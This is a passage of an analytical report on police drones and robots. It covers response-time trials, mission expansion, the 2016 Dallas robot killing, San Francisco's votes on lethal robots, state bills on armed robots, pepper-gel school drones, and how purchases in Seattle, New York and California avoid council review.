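- When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74 percent of the time.
- In 19.5 percent of deployments the pilot decided that no officer needed to come.

It is unclear whether the calls behind the 4.6- and 12.3-minute figures were assigned at random, so the effect of the drones could be smaller than that gap. Much of their advantage comes from leaving before dispatch. A drone also can't stop an assault or treat a wound, so its earlier arrival doesn't necessarily mean that help comes sooner.

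The trial measured response times and workload. It did not track whether the drones' purpose changed, and five months would probably be too short to detect such a change. Mourtgos said he could not yet comment on specific safety outcomes and knew of no research on racial disparities in drone use or on which neighborhoods get the drones. He also declined to say whether the programs are worth their cost, because response times cannot determine how much surveillance people should accept.

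A change of purpose would be hard to spot in Montgomery County because the police department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program* offers air support to "911 or police generated calls for service", and an officer can generate a call for almost any reason. However, the county has publicly ruled out patrols, passive surveillance and face recognition.

Trials can lead to wider use. In March 2026, San Francisco police registered a trial that sends drones to some lower-priority calls and compares waiting and response times. The results are meant to inform commanders' decisions about expansion, according to the department's *Trial Phoenix*. Drones will probably prove faster at these calls, which would give the department evidence for sending them to more minor calls. The trial won't show whether residents want that.

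### New tasks and new sensors

San Francisco police already use drones for more than an early view of emergencies. Voters approved police drones in 2024 as part of a public safety measure. Flight logs analyzed in *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) show that flights rose from dozens a month that summer to more than 600 in February 2026, mostly over three neighborhoods. Stolen vehicles were the most common reason. The reporters watched one drone follow a stolen minivan for blocks until undercover officers moved in. The number of flights per resident is similar to that in Chula Vista, which has about a third as many people. The 2024 measure openly covered surveillance as well as emergency response, so this growth is within an authorized purpose.

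Renton, a city near Seattle, bought its first drone in 2015 to photograph serious collisions, because surveying a crash by hand could close a road for hours. Most divisions of the city's police department now use drones. Patrol officers use them to look for suspects and missing people, and the SWAT team uses them to sweep buildings. Each new use is easy to defend, and together they have turned a crash-mapping tool into a general police tool. Whether this is function creep or open expansion depends on whether anyone outside the department approved the new uses.

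New York police sent drones to private gatherings. Before the Labor Day weekend of 2023, they announced that drones would check complaints about large parties, including those in backyards. A rule like Chula Vista's would have allowed these flights because they began with a complaint, even though they put a police camera over people at home who were mostly doing nothing illegal. The department was also testing drones for public safety warnings that year, according to The Marshall Project (2023). In May 2024 it planned to send them to alerts from gunshot detectors, according to Criminal Legal News' *Chula Vista's Police Drones*. A sensor could then prompt a flight without anyone calling the police.

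Everett has a similar arrangement with license plate readers. Flock supplied both the city's drones and its plate cameras, and when a camera spots a wanted car, the pilot can send a drone to it. The Herald's *Everett’s Drone as First Responder program underway* (2026) reports that the drones can read plates themselves, but that a police sergeant said the city does not use them that way. In February 2026 Everett paused its plate cameras over a public records problem but kept flying the drones. A city in that position could turn off its plate cameras and still have drones able to read plates.

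Police could add face recognition to drone programs in the same way. While Chula Vista's case was before the California Supreme Court, the Los Angeles County Police Chiefs' Association wrote in support of the city that drone data can be combined with plate readers and other cameras and "enhanced" by face recognition. The association was describing what is possible, which is not evidence that any department does it. But police could later use video recorded for a welfare check to identify the people in it, without a new drone or flight.

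Everett's drone policy bans random surveillance, monitoring of activity protected by the First Amendment and flights solely for immigration enforcement. The city has still found new uses for its drones within months. They surveyed flood damage before police warned people in riverside camps to leave, and followed a stolen car that police in the next city had reported. Firefighters study the footage to review their tactics. Few residents would object to any of these uses, so listing new ones each year would do the department little harm.

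### Federal flight rules

For years the main limit on these programs was a federal safety rule. Drone pilots normally have to keep the aircraft in sight, and a department needs the FAA's permission to fly farther. In May 2019 Chula Vista became the first police department allowed to do so over a city, which extended its range from one mile to three. In March 2021 it gained permission to launch from anywhere in the city.

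Chula Vista's officers also made it easier for other agencies to follow their example. In March 2020 a captain helped draft an application to fly drones made by the American company Skydio. According to an email quoted in Voice of San Diego's *Chula Vista PD's Drone Program Opened a Revolving Door for Officers*, the draft was meant to be generic enough for other agencies to copy. The captain later went to work for Axon, which sells police technology.

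In April 2025 the FAA simplified its waiver process for first-responder drone programs. It had granted 976 of these waivers in the previous seven years, and it granted more than that in the next ten months. By February 2026 over 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies held one of the new waivers, Beryl Lipton reported in August in Techdirt's *drone as first responder* section. Many of the agencies have not started flying yet.

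Mourtgos understands the law to still require a person to supervise each flight, but fewer people can now run more drones. In Montgomery County, a pilot on the roof has had to keep each drone in sight. Mourtgos hopes to study launch pods that would make that pilot unnecessary. This would remove a staffing cost that now discourages trivial flights.

The FAA judges whether a flight is safe for other aircraft and for people below, but it does not regulate what the police look at. Its slow approvals used to limit how many departments could fly cameras over a city, and that limit has largely gone. The remaining limits are rules about purpose, such as state laws that require a warrant for some drone flights, local decisions like the one that halted an expansion in St. Paul, Minnesota, and departments' own policies.

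## How does a robot bought for bomb disposal come to be used for force?

A robot that can carry bomb-disposal tools to places too dangerous for people can also carry a weapon there. Police in Dallas used one to kill a gunman in July 2016. In 2022, police in two Californian cities sought standing permission to use robots for deadly force in extreme cases, but neither ended up with it. State lawmakers have since argued over banning armed police robots, and a private company has begun installing in American schools drones that spray pepper gel.

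### Dallas, July 2016

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire during a protest against police brutality in downtown Dallas. He killed four city police officers and a transit officer, and injured nine other people. Police cornered him in an El Centro College building and negotiated with him.

The police chief, David Brown, said shortly afterwards that he decided to use the robot because negotiations had failed, the Texas radio station KFYO reported. His command staff agreed to the plan, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*. Officers then sent in a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot with an explosive, which killed Johnson.

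News reports on the decision mention no written policy on using a robot as a weapon. Dallas probably had none, since no American police department had killed anyone with a robot before. The department's general rules on force would still have applied, but as Isaacs and colleagues point out, such rules assume that the officer using force is at the scene. Brown's commanders therefore had a general power to use deadly force and a robot that could deliver it, and no rule on the public record limited the robot to bomb disposal.

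On January 31, 2018, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. The review was routine because a grand jury has to examine every police shooting, according to the prosecutor in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The decision did not settle whether police may use robots this way in general, since a grand jury decides only whether to bring charges in one case. Officials withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), so outsiders cannot tell how the talks broke down or whether Johnson could still have shot anyone when the robot reached him.

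Judged by the four facts, the killing went beyond the robot's authorized purpose, and only police commanders approved it, during the emergency. But it happened only once, and an emergency use becomes function creep when a department repeats it or other departments treat it as permission.

### Oakland and San Francisco try to write a rule

California's military equipment law required police departments to list certain equipment, including remote-controlled robots, and get elected officials to approve its uses. Police therefore had to state in writing what their existing robots were for, including whether they could be used to kill. Har and Lauer (2022) reported in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* that by early December 2022 only Oakland and San Francisco had publicly discussed robots as part of this process.

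Oakland's police asked the city council for authority to use robots for lethal force, then dropped the request in October 2022, according to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022).

San Francisco's police wanted to be able to use robots they already owned, most of which dated from before 2014, for deadly force. Their draft policy allowed this when the risk to life outweighed any other force option. On November 29 the city's Board of Supervisors tightened the draft, requiring that loss of life be imminent and that officers first try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude after considering them that they would not work. Only the chief or one of two other senior commanders could give the order. The police chief, William Scott, called deadly force by robot "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement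 Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

The Dallas killing was an emergency response in another city, but it would probably have met the conditions in the supervisors' written rule, because police had negotiated first and the chief made the decision.

The rule lasted a week. San Francisco ordinances need two votes, and Axios described the second as usually perfunctory, but this time opponents campaigned between the two. The roll calls come from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022).

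| Date in 2022 | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 29 | Ban deadly force by robot | Failed, 5–6 |
| November 29 | Policy allowing it in narrow cases | Passed first vote, 8–3 |
| December 6 | Replace the permission with a ban | Passed, 8–3 |
| December 13 | Final passage, with the ban | Passed, 10–1 |

The reversal was less dramatic than it looked. Five supervisors who had voted for the permission voted for the ban a week later, but three of them had also backed the ban on November 29 and accepted the narrow permission only after the ban failed. Only three of the eleven supervisors changed their votes on the ban itself, and one of those three had opposed the permission all along. Gordon Mar, who had backed the ban and then the permission, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change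 Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

San Francisco decided the question publicly, holding 11 hearings between May and December (San Francisco Police Department, 2023). The law that required the vote gave police an occasion to ask for lethal authority and the public a chance to refuse it. Without that law, a commander could have made the same decision during a standoff, as Brown did.

### What San Francisco's policy leaves open

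The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still bars deadly force by robot. It limits robots to training, criminal apprehensions, critical incidents, urgent circumstances, warrants and the assessment of suspicious devices, and requires officers to log each use. No officer, suspect or bystander was injured when police used a robot in 2025, according to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). In June 2026 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to approve that report and the equipment's continued use (*Resolution No. 390-26*, 2026).

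The ban covers only deadly force. The section on ground robots does not mention less-lethal force, such as pepper spray, Tasers and rubber bullets. EFF therefore considers the ban too narrow and wants cities to forbid robots and drones from causing any bodily harm.

Police who wanted to put pepper spray on a robot could argue that "criminal apprehensions" already covers it. The argument would be weak, because state law requires a new vote before police use equipment in ways the supervisors have not approved, and the department has told the supervisors that it owns no weaponized vehicles. Still, one more sentence in the policy would remove the doubt. The policy also groups the robots' attachments for breaking open suspicious packages with door-breaching tools, whose approved uses include encounters with barricaded suspects and active shooters. The ban on deadly force still applies to these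 attachments, but the list of uses was evidently not written for them.

### The arguments, tested on Dallas

Supporters of using robots for force argue that distance gives officers time. An officer facing an armed person may have a second to decide whether to shoot, and fear can distort that decision. An operator behind cover can hold fire when the situation is unclear and let negotiators work. The operator may also be able to use a Taser through the robot, while an officer would have to get fairly close to fire one. The Robot Report noted that some people expected robots to reduce killings, since officers often shoot because they think their own lives are in danger.

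The Dallas case gives this argument little support. Police had distance and used it to end the standoff sooner rather than to give the negotiators more time. That may have been the right choice if Johnson still threatened people nearby.

Supporters make a stronger argument when they say that a robot can take a risk no person should. Any officer who approached Johnson would have faced a man who had just killed five officers. That is a good reason to send a robot, but it doesn't determine what the robot should carry. In the Barnstable standoff, police followed their robots with tear gas, and the gunman surrendered. Nobody can know whether gas would have worked in Dallas, but Barnstable shows that police had more choices than storming a building or killing the person inside.

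Critics fear that using force becomes easier when the target is a figure on a screen, and Isaacs and colleagues cite research on military drones in support. Dallas is poor evidence for this fear, because commanders turned to the robot after five deaths and failed negotiations. American police have not rushed to copy Dallas either. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had made specialized explosives for ending standoffs but that departments did not want them. But critics are worried about what happens once such force is routine, and no American department has reached that point.

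Another objection is that a remote system spreads responsibility among many people, so that nobody feels accountable. Several people took part in the Dallas decision, but Brown publicly said it was his. Isaacs and colleagues add that a group deciding away from the danger may be calmer. San Francisco's short-lived rule offered a partial remedy by naming the three commanders who could give the order. It would have identified the person responsible, but it would not have ensured that the public could see the evidence, which was the larger problem in Dallas.

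### Self-defense without a person in danger

American law generally allows police to use deadly force to protect people, not equipment. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the suspect poses a serious threat to the officer or others. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), it held that force must be reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, but a robot's operator may be a block away.

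An operator in that position cannot plead self-defense. A suspect who shoots at the robot is destroying property, which may be a crime but does not justify killing anyone, even if the robot cost $268,000, as one of San Francisco's did. The operator can justify lethal force only as defense of other people, and the strength of that justification depends on who is within the suspect's reach.

| Situation | Who is in danger | Justification for deadly force |
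|---|---|---|
| A gunman alone in a house shoots at a robot, with officers and neighbors out of range | Nobody at that moment | Very weak, because police can wait |
| A gunman is about to kill a hostage | The hostage | As strong as it would be without a robot |
| A gunman who has killed is cornered and still armed, as in Dallas | Anyone he can still shoot | Depends on his reach and on whether police can safely wait |

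In Dallas, Johnson could have targeted people as well as the robot. He had killed people that night, and officers surrounded him. The police could plausibly claim to be defending others, but the withheld evidence would show how strong that claim was.

Police could also argue that an officer must eventually go in, and that deadly force protects that officer. If courts accepted this, the robot would keep officers safe without reducing the situations in which police can justify killing, because police could still cite a danger that nobody had yet faced. A use policy could hold police to the supporters' promise of fewer killings by allowing deadly force by robot only when someone is in immediate danger, not counting officers who can stay back.

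### Force by police robots since 2016

Nobody appears to have published a full list of the times American police have used force through a robot. In 2022 experts told Har and Lauer that robots were still rarely used to kill. Less-lethal force is probably more common. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote in his 2024 veto of a bill on armed robots that police "sometimes" use remote-controlled robots to apply such force to armed, barricaded suspects, to drive them out or to protect officers. Police Magazine observed that his wording closely followed the police lobby's, so his statement is evidence that the practice exists but not of how often it happens.

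Police have also used robots to take weapons away. Deputies in Sacramento County, California, disarmed a suspect with a magnet on a drone, according to *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026). Sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County did something similar with a ground robot in 2016. Both cases support the argument that a robot can end a confrontation without a shot. Isaacs and colleagues report that police abroad have used robots that fire pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

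### State laws and bills

Several states banned armed police drones before most departments flew drones. Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin had done so by 2017, and Florida followed later that year, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*. Illinois passed restrictions in 2023. These drone laws do not necessarily cover ground robots, such as the one police used to kill a man in Dallas.

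*An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2026) is the most developed proposal to cover both. It would make it a crime to build, sell, own or operate a robot fitted with a weapon, punishable by at least 18 months in prison. Weapons would include irritants and projectiles as well as guns and explosives. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. Nobody, including police, could use a robot to physically restrain a person. Police would have to report every use of an armed robot each quarter, and people harmed by a violation could sue.

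This bill would have prohibited the Dallas killing, because its only emergency exception covers force against property. It would also close the gap in San Francisco's policy, since it would count a robot carrying pepper spray as armed. It is unclear how the bill would apply if police used force on a door or wall with a suspect behind it.

Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) reports that the Massachusetts House passed the bill 155–1 and that Boston Dynamics, which had pledged with other manufacturers not to arm its robots, testified in favor of the Senate version. The legislature's formal session ended on July 31, 2026, and a month later LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in a Senate committee.

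California's bill got further, passing the Assembly 71–0, according to an analysis by the California Senate Public Safety Committee, and the Senate unanimously. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would stop police from using robots in ways that might help. A later bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 93* (2025), would make operating an armed robot a minor offense.

New York lawmakers have proposed a ban on weaponizing robots that would exempt police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. A related bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), went to committee in January 2025. A ban with that exemption would not address function creep in police robots.

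| State | Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida and seven others | Ban on armed police drones | Law by the end of 2017 |
| Illinois | Restrictions on weapons and face recognition on police drones | Law since 2023 |
| Massachusetts | Ban on armed robots and drones, with narrow police exceptions | Passed the House; in Senate committee, August 2026 |
| California (AB 2681) | Ban on armed robots | Vetoed, September 2024 |
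| California (SB 93) | Minor offense to operate an armed robot | In committee since March 2025 |
| New York | Ban on armed robots and drones | Sent to committee, January 2025 |

EFF argues that whether police arm their drones now depends more on companies' own commitments than on law. That is a fair claim about states that haven't banned armed drones, but too sweeping for the rest.

### Pepper-gel drones in schools

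Florida, which banned armed police drones in 2017, is now paying for drones that can spray people in schools. Mithril Defense, a Texas company, stores its Campus Guardian Angel drones in boxes on campus. A teacher raises the alarm with an app or a panic button, and the company's pilots fly the drones remotely. The drones can flash lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel or ram an attacker at 60 miles per hour. At least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to get them in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Deltona High School, near Orlando, was the first and has 40 drones, according to the television station WTXL.

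The company's staff pilot these drones, so a law that restricts only police use of armed machines may not cover them. Police would still be involved, since the local sheriff supports the program and an attack would bring officers into the same corridors.

Supporters of school drones point out that most of the shooting in a school attack happens in the first two minutes, often before police arrive. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. Georgia's pilot program will include schools without a police officer based on campus, where a quick response from a distance would matter most. The self-defense problem is smaller in a school attack than in a standoff, because the drone pilots would be protecting children in immediate danger.

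There is little evidence that the drones work. The company has tested them in simulations but never in a real shooting. EFF notes that online demonstrations show them hitting stationary mannequins. It also warns that an attacker might shoot at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, worries that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the attacker. In 2022, similar fears led Axon to halt work on a drone armed with a Taser.

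These drones were sold to schools as a defense against shooters, but Mithril's founder, Justin Marston, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they could also respond if a student pulled a knife, though they would not break up a schoolyard fight. That use is defensible because a knife can kill, but it extends the drones' purpose to any potentially lethal threat, and someone has to judge which fights qualify. Florida plans to review violent incidents, measure response times and survey parents, students and staff about whether they feel safer. With a record of why staff summoned the drones each time and what the pilots did, the state could see whether they were used only against potentially lethal threats.

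## Who approves the purchase of a police robot, and how can a purchase avoid review?

Seattle's police acquired a robot dog in 2026 after two approvals, neither of which required anyone to decide whether the city should own one. On April 14 the city council accepted a grant that covered most of the robot's cost, without discussing the robot. Three days later the city's technology department found that a 2023 policy already applied to it.

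### The ordinary route

A police department that wants an expensive machine normally starts by requesting it in its annual budget. If the mayor and council agree, the city describes what it needs and invites companies to bid. The council approves the spending or the contract, and the department signs. Outsiders can notice the plan at any of these steps.

Public procurement notices can reveal a planned purchase even when no council reviews it. In August 2026 reporters found a federal notice showing that ICE wanted to spend up to $2 million on robot dogs (ABC News, *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs*, 2026). By November Boston Dynamics had agreed to sell the agency $1.3 million worth of Spots, and dozens of the company's employees had signed a petition against the sale (The Seattle Focal, *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance*, 2026).

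The ordinary approval process can also be rushed. Spokane, Washington, hosted Egypt's base camp for the 2026 World Cup, and its council voted 6–1 to buy four surveillance drones and road barriers to protect the team. The Spokesman-Review's *Spokane police to receive barriers and AI-powered drones to protect Team Egypt* reports that Sarah Dixit, the only member to vote no, objected to the speed of the process and to the possibility that the drones would watch protests. Her objection is on the record because the council voted on the drones themselves.

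### Ways round the ordinary route

Federal grants pay for equipment that a city might not buy with its own money. The police usually write the application, and the council gets involved near the end, when refusing means giving up the money. Seattle acquired its robot this way.

Forfeited money comes from cash and property that the authorities seize and keep. New York spent $750,000 of it on its two Digidogs in 2023. A department may use forfeited money from federal cases to add to its budget but not to replace any of it, which encourages departments to spend it on extras, as robots often are.

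Honolulu's police bought their Spot robot for about $150,000 with federal pandemic relief money. Congress provided that money for the costs of the pandemic, so using the robot to screen homeless people for COVID-19 was probably within its authorized purpose and not function creep. Sending it to standoffs later would need a new decision.

A police department can get a robot as a gift without a budget request or bidding. A police charity offered Los Angeles one particular robot, so the council could accept or refuse it but had no rival offers to compare. The council still debated the gift and demanded regular reports on the robot's use. Seattle's $362,000 robot received far less scrutiny.

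Loans and trials put a robot into service before anyone has to justify buying it. The Massachusetts State Police, for example, borrowed a Spot in 2019 and bought their first one the next year, when they could already point to experience with the machine.

A city can also skip competition by deciding that only one supplier makes what it needs. Police can make this more likely by describing the need narrowly. Many companies could supply a robot that inspects suspicious packages, but far fewer could supply one that walks on four legs, climbs stairs and opens doors.

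### Seattle's grant package

Seattle's robot is a version of Spot sold under the name Radeco and set up for explosives work. The police made a reasonable case for it. KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026) reports that some of the bomb squad's older robots are nearly 20 years old, and that Spot weighs less than 100 pounds and fits in an ordinary pickup truck. An operator nearly a mile away can have it open a door, go inside, lift a device and put it in a safe container. TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026) reports that the squad's five other robots run on treads, and that the police say Spot cannot carry weapons and does not use face recognition.

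The police justified the new robot by citing "critical gaps" in detecting dangerous objects and preventing terrorism, but did not explain what the gaps were or whether the older robots had ever failed. The Seattle Focal found that reports of explosions and bomb threats fell from 73 in the first ten months of 2025 to 53 in the same period of 2026. The squad responded to two "critical" bomb threats that year, and neither involved an explosive. These figures are a weak argument against owning a bomb robot, because its value lies in the rare case when the bomb is real, but they are a better reason to ask why the squad needs two.

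The robot cost just over $362,000, including about $3,000 for staff. It was part of a $1.2 million package that also contained an $824,000 patrol boat and six communication devices. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid 75 percent of the package through a port security grant, and Seattle paid about $304,000. If the same split applied to each item, the city spent roughly $90,000 of its own money on the robot.

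The council accepted the grant in CB 121187, a bill covering millions of dollars in funding from "non-City sources." The agenda in Seattle Channel's *City Council 4/14/2026* (2026) lists it with five other bills and a resolution, on matters such as the library levy and homelessness, for a meeting that lasted two and a quarter hours. A resident who read that agenda would have had no reason to expect a robot. The council passed the bill unanimously without discussing the robot or the city's share of the cost.

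Bundling grants like this is normal, and a council doesn't have time to debate every radio. But nothing in the process distinguished the robot from the radios. A one-line note listing any surveillance technology in the package would have done so with almost no extra work.

### How Seattle's surveillance ordinance works

Seattle has required some form of approval for surveillance equipment since 2013, partly because of police drones. The preamble to Seattle City Council's *Ordinance No. 124142* (2013) refers to the city's acquisition of drones, which the police had bought with a federal grant. The ordinance required departments to get approval for certain equipment and to write rules for its use. In nearly four years the council approved no such rules, and departments kept acquiring equipment. The council then replaced the ordinance with a stricter one, *CB 118930* (2017).

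1. Before a department acquires a new kind of technology, it sends an assessment to the city's Privacy Office.
2. Staff decide whether the technology counts as surveillance. The main test is whether its primary purpose is to observe or analyze identifiable people in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, free speech or racial equity. Body-worn cameras and cameras on police vehicles are exempt.
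3. If it is surveillance technology and new to the city, the department must write a Surveillance Impact Report, and the council must approve the technology by ordinance before the city acquires it.
4. If the council has already approved a report on similar technology, staff look for a "material change", meaning new capabilities or uses that the report did not include. A material change has to go back to the council. Without one, the department can go ahead.
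5. The city's chief technology officer sends the council a list of these decisions within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

Material changes do reach the council. In June 2025, for example, the council adopted a material change to the impact report on police tracking devices, according to Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026).

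The fourth step allows approval under an existing policy, in which officials treat a new device as already approved on the claim that an earlier policy for other equipment covers it. Some such rule is necessary, since a council should not have to vote each time a department replaces a worn-out camera. The danger is that each new model does a little more than the last, and city staff rather than elected officials compare them.

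### The review of the robot

In Seattle Information Technology's quarterly report, staff classed the robot as surveillance technology because it can collect personally identifiable data. They answered "no" when asked whether it raised reasonable concerns about civil liberties or racial equity. They concluded that it was associated with an existing impact report and was not a material change.

That conclusion may be right, because the robot's stated job is to inspect and handle dangerous devices, which bomb squad robots already did. But the police were promoting the robot for things the older ones did badly or not at all, such as climbing stairs. Unless the 2023 policy already described those abilities, they look like the "new capabilities" that must go back to the council under the ordinance. Staff did not explain their comparison, though they did explain some of their other decisions that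 quarter, noting for example that a set of GPS trackers replaced existing equipment.

When Seattle's city council approved the police's remotely operated vehicles in 2023, it considered them in one batch with tools that extract data from phones and laptops, mapping software, hidden cameras and hidden GPS trackers. The police were already using all of these tools, so the review was retroactive. South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) reported residents' complaints that the council had ignored recommendations from advocates and from the city's own surveillance advisory group. The 2023 approval also covered the robot dog that arrived three years later, although the council had divided its attention between robots and tools such as phone-cracking software.

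In the same quarter, by contrast, staff required a new impact report for drones the fire department wanted, even though the drones would not record video and the department would not use them to identify individuals. Of the 104 technologies and projects reviewed that quarter, only the drones needed a new report. Eleven police requests went through under existing reports. Most of the eleven were routine, including forensic laptops and a license for phone-unlocking software, but the comparison suggests that an old report on file can matter more than what the new machine can do.

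According to the police account reported by KIRO 7, the council approved the money after a review of privacy and security concerns, but the technology department's form is dated April 17, three days after the vote. The request was probably already pending when the council voted, because its case number is lower than that of a translation app cleared on April 2. The late date did not necessarily breach the ordinance, which requires a review before the city acquires a technology, not before the council accepts the money. Still, council members voted without the review, and nobody had to send them the result until July 30, although the police had the robot before the World Cup began in June.

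Another possible explanation is that this review covers a second robot. The form describes the robot as "additional", to be acquired "on top of" the port security grant. The first robot's review would then be in an earlier quarter's list, which would fit the police account. The wording may also just be imprecise.

A police spokesman, Detective Shane Weatherford, said in November that a second robot was "in the works", but the department has not said how it will pay for the robot. The existing decision probably covers a second robot of the same model, which would hardly count as a material change. The council would then have a say only over the money, and only if the purchase needed new funds.

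Amy Sundberg, in *Seattle Police Department Enjoys Unique Privileges, Insulation from Accountability* (2026), argues that Seattle's police and fire departments often follow their own rules despite formal oversight. The robot case supports only part of her argument, because the police appear to have followed the ordinance and the fire department was treated more strictly. The ordinance's weakness is that it lets staff decide, without a hearing, that the council has already given its approval.

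Palo Alto, California, requires approval earlier in the process. Under a section of its code titled *Council approval required for contracts, agreements, grant applications and donations*, the council must approve grant applications and gifts involving surveillance technology, contracts of any size to acquire it, and any use beyond what the council has already approved. A department seeking a grant for a robot that counted as surveillance technology would need the council's permission before applying.

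### New York's camera policy

New York went further than Seattle in allowing new technology under existing policies. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy on the impact and use of each surveillance technology. They must publish a draft at least 90 days before they start using a new technology, and the public has 45 days to comment, but the council does not vote. When the police add to a technology already covered by a policy, they can publish an addition to that policy instead of a new one.

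The New York Police Department put its robot dogs, called Digidogs, under a policy for "situational awareness cameras", and in 2023 it added the K5 patrol robot to the same policy. That label describes a Digidog's camera but leaves out attachments such as the arm. The city's inspector general for the police, who audits compliance with the POST Act, criticized that omission in 2024.

Seattle's earlier policy was at least about robots, but New York's was about a different kind of device, so it had no natural place for questions that robots raise, such as when one may enter a home. The New York police had to answer some of those questions when they wrote a separate policy for their tactical robots in February 2026. Residents can now hold the police to the limits in that policy, although under the POST Act the police write those limits and can revise them.

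### California's military equipment law

AB 481, which California passed in 2021, bases review on the type of equipment rather than on the money or data involved. Its list of "military equipment" includes remotely piloted ground and aerial vehicles, so the law covers these robots even if nobody considers them surveillance tools.

Local police need approval from their governing body, usually a city council or county board, before they do any of the following:

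- apply for a grant or accept a donation for the equipment
- buy, borrow or lease it
- invite proposals from suppliers
- use it with another agency inside the governing body's territory
- use new or existing equipment for a purpose, or in a manner, that the governing body has not approved

Together, these conditions cover almost every way to avoid the usual approval process. The last is close to a legal ban on function creep, because it requires an open decision before a robot's use changes.

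The police must post a proposed use policy online at least 30 days before a public hearing. The policy must describe each type of equipment, its quantity, capabilities, cost and authorized uses, the training required and how the public can complain. Before approving the policy, elected officials must find that it protects the public's civil rights and that the equipment is necessary because no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. For a purchase, they must also find that the equipment is reasonably cost-effective.

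The police must then publish an annual report that covers how and why they used each type of equipment, complaints, internal audit results, any violations of the policy, costs, the quantity they hold and what they plan to buy in the next year. They must hold a public meeting within 30 days of releasing it, and the governing body votes each year on whether to renew its approval. Under these rules, the public would learn of a plan to buy a second robot dog from the annual report instead of from a spokesman's answer to a reporter.

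| Law | Who approves a new robot | How a robot can come under an old approval |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle's 2017 ordinance | The council, if staff find that the robot is surveillance technology and no earlier report covers it | Staff decide that it brings no new capability or use |
| New York's POST Act | Nobody outside the police; they publish a policy and take comments | Police add it to an existing policy |
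| California's AB 481 | The city council or county board | It matches a type of equipment and a use that the approved policy already describes |

The law's effects include San Francisco's public votes on lethal force by robot. The latest annual report also gives the number of the city's robots and how many times they were deployed. Seattle's police have not provided a deployment count for their new robot.

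Compliance with AB 481 depends heavily on local officials, because the law sets no penalties and no state agency enforces it. A department that files a report with little detail has to worry mainly about its own council or a lawsuit. Departments had until May 2022 to start seeking approval for equipment they already owned. By that December, only Oakland and San Francisco had publicly discussed robots as part of the process, although bomb squads elsewhere in California had them too. Some councils had probably approved robots as entries on a long equipment list, much as Seattle's council approved one as part of a grant package.

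Broad wording also weakens the law. San Francisco's policy allows robots in "criminal apprehensions", a phrase that covers a great deal of police work. Departments must seek approval for a new purpose only if their approved policy doesn't already cover it, so a department with a broad enough policy may never need to ask again.

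## What would community consent require, and how often is it obtained?

California law requires elected officials to vote on police robots, but a vote does not always mean that the community has agreed to them. In December 2025 San Diego's city council approved 54 police surveillance policies in one evening, 52 of them unanimously. One of the 52 covered SWAT robots that the police were already using, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Hundreds of residents spoke at the meeting, but the council split only on the policies for streetlight cameras and plate readers.

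### Five conditions

The rules doctors follow before operating on a patient suggest what a community's consent to a police robot would involve.

1. Consent comes before use, while refusing is still cheap. ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* recommends holding the public debate before police even seek funding.
2. Residents are informed. They know what the robot and its attachments can do, what it costs and who will receive its data.
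3. Consent is specific to a purpose. Agreeing to a robot that inspects suspicious packages is not agreeing to one that patrols.
4. The people most affected give it, including those who live where police will use the robot most.
5. The community can withdraw it, and police then stop using the robot.

The third condition matters most for function creep, because it sets the authorized purpose, which anyone can compare with later uses. The fifth matters once someone finds creep, since residents can do little about creep if they can't end the program.

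### Where the comparison with a patient fails

A patient can refuse an operation, but residents who object to police drones still live under them, so community consent always involves some people deciding for others.

The burden may also fall mainly on people who are outvoted. Chula Vista's drones spend far more time over the poorer west side, so a citywide majority could approve them and bear little of the burden. But most of the priority calls also come from the west side, so the people most affected include callers who want a drone to come and neighbors who don't want it filming their yards. Giving every resident a veto would deprive the callers of help. And no one expects police to get an armed suspect's permission before sending in a robot. Consent can therefore apply to the general rules for a robot but not to each use of it.

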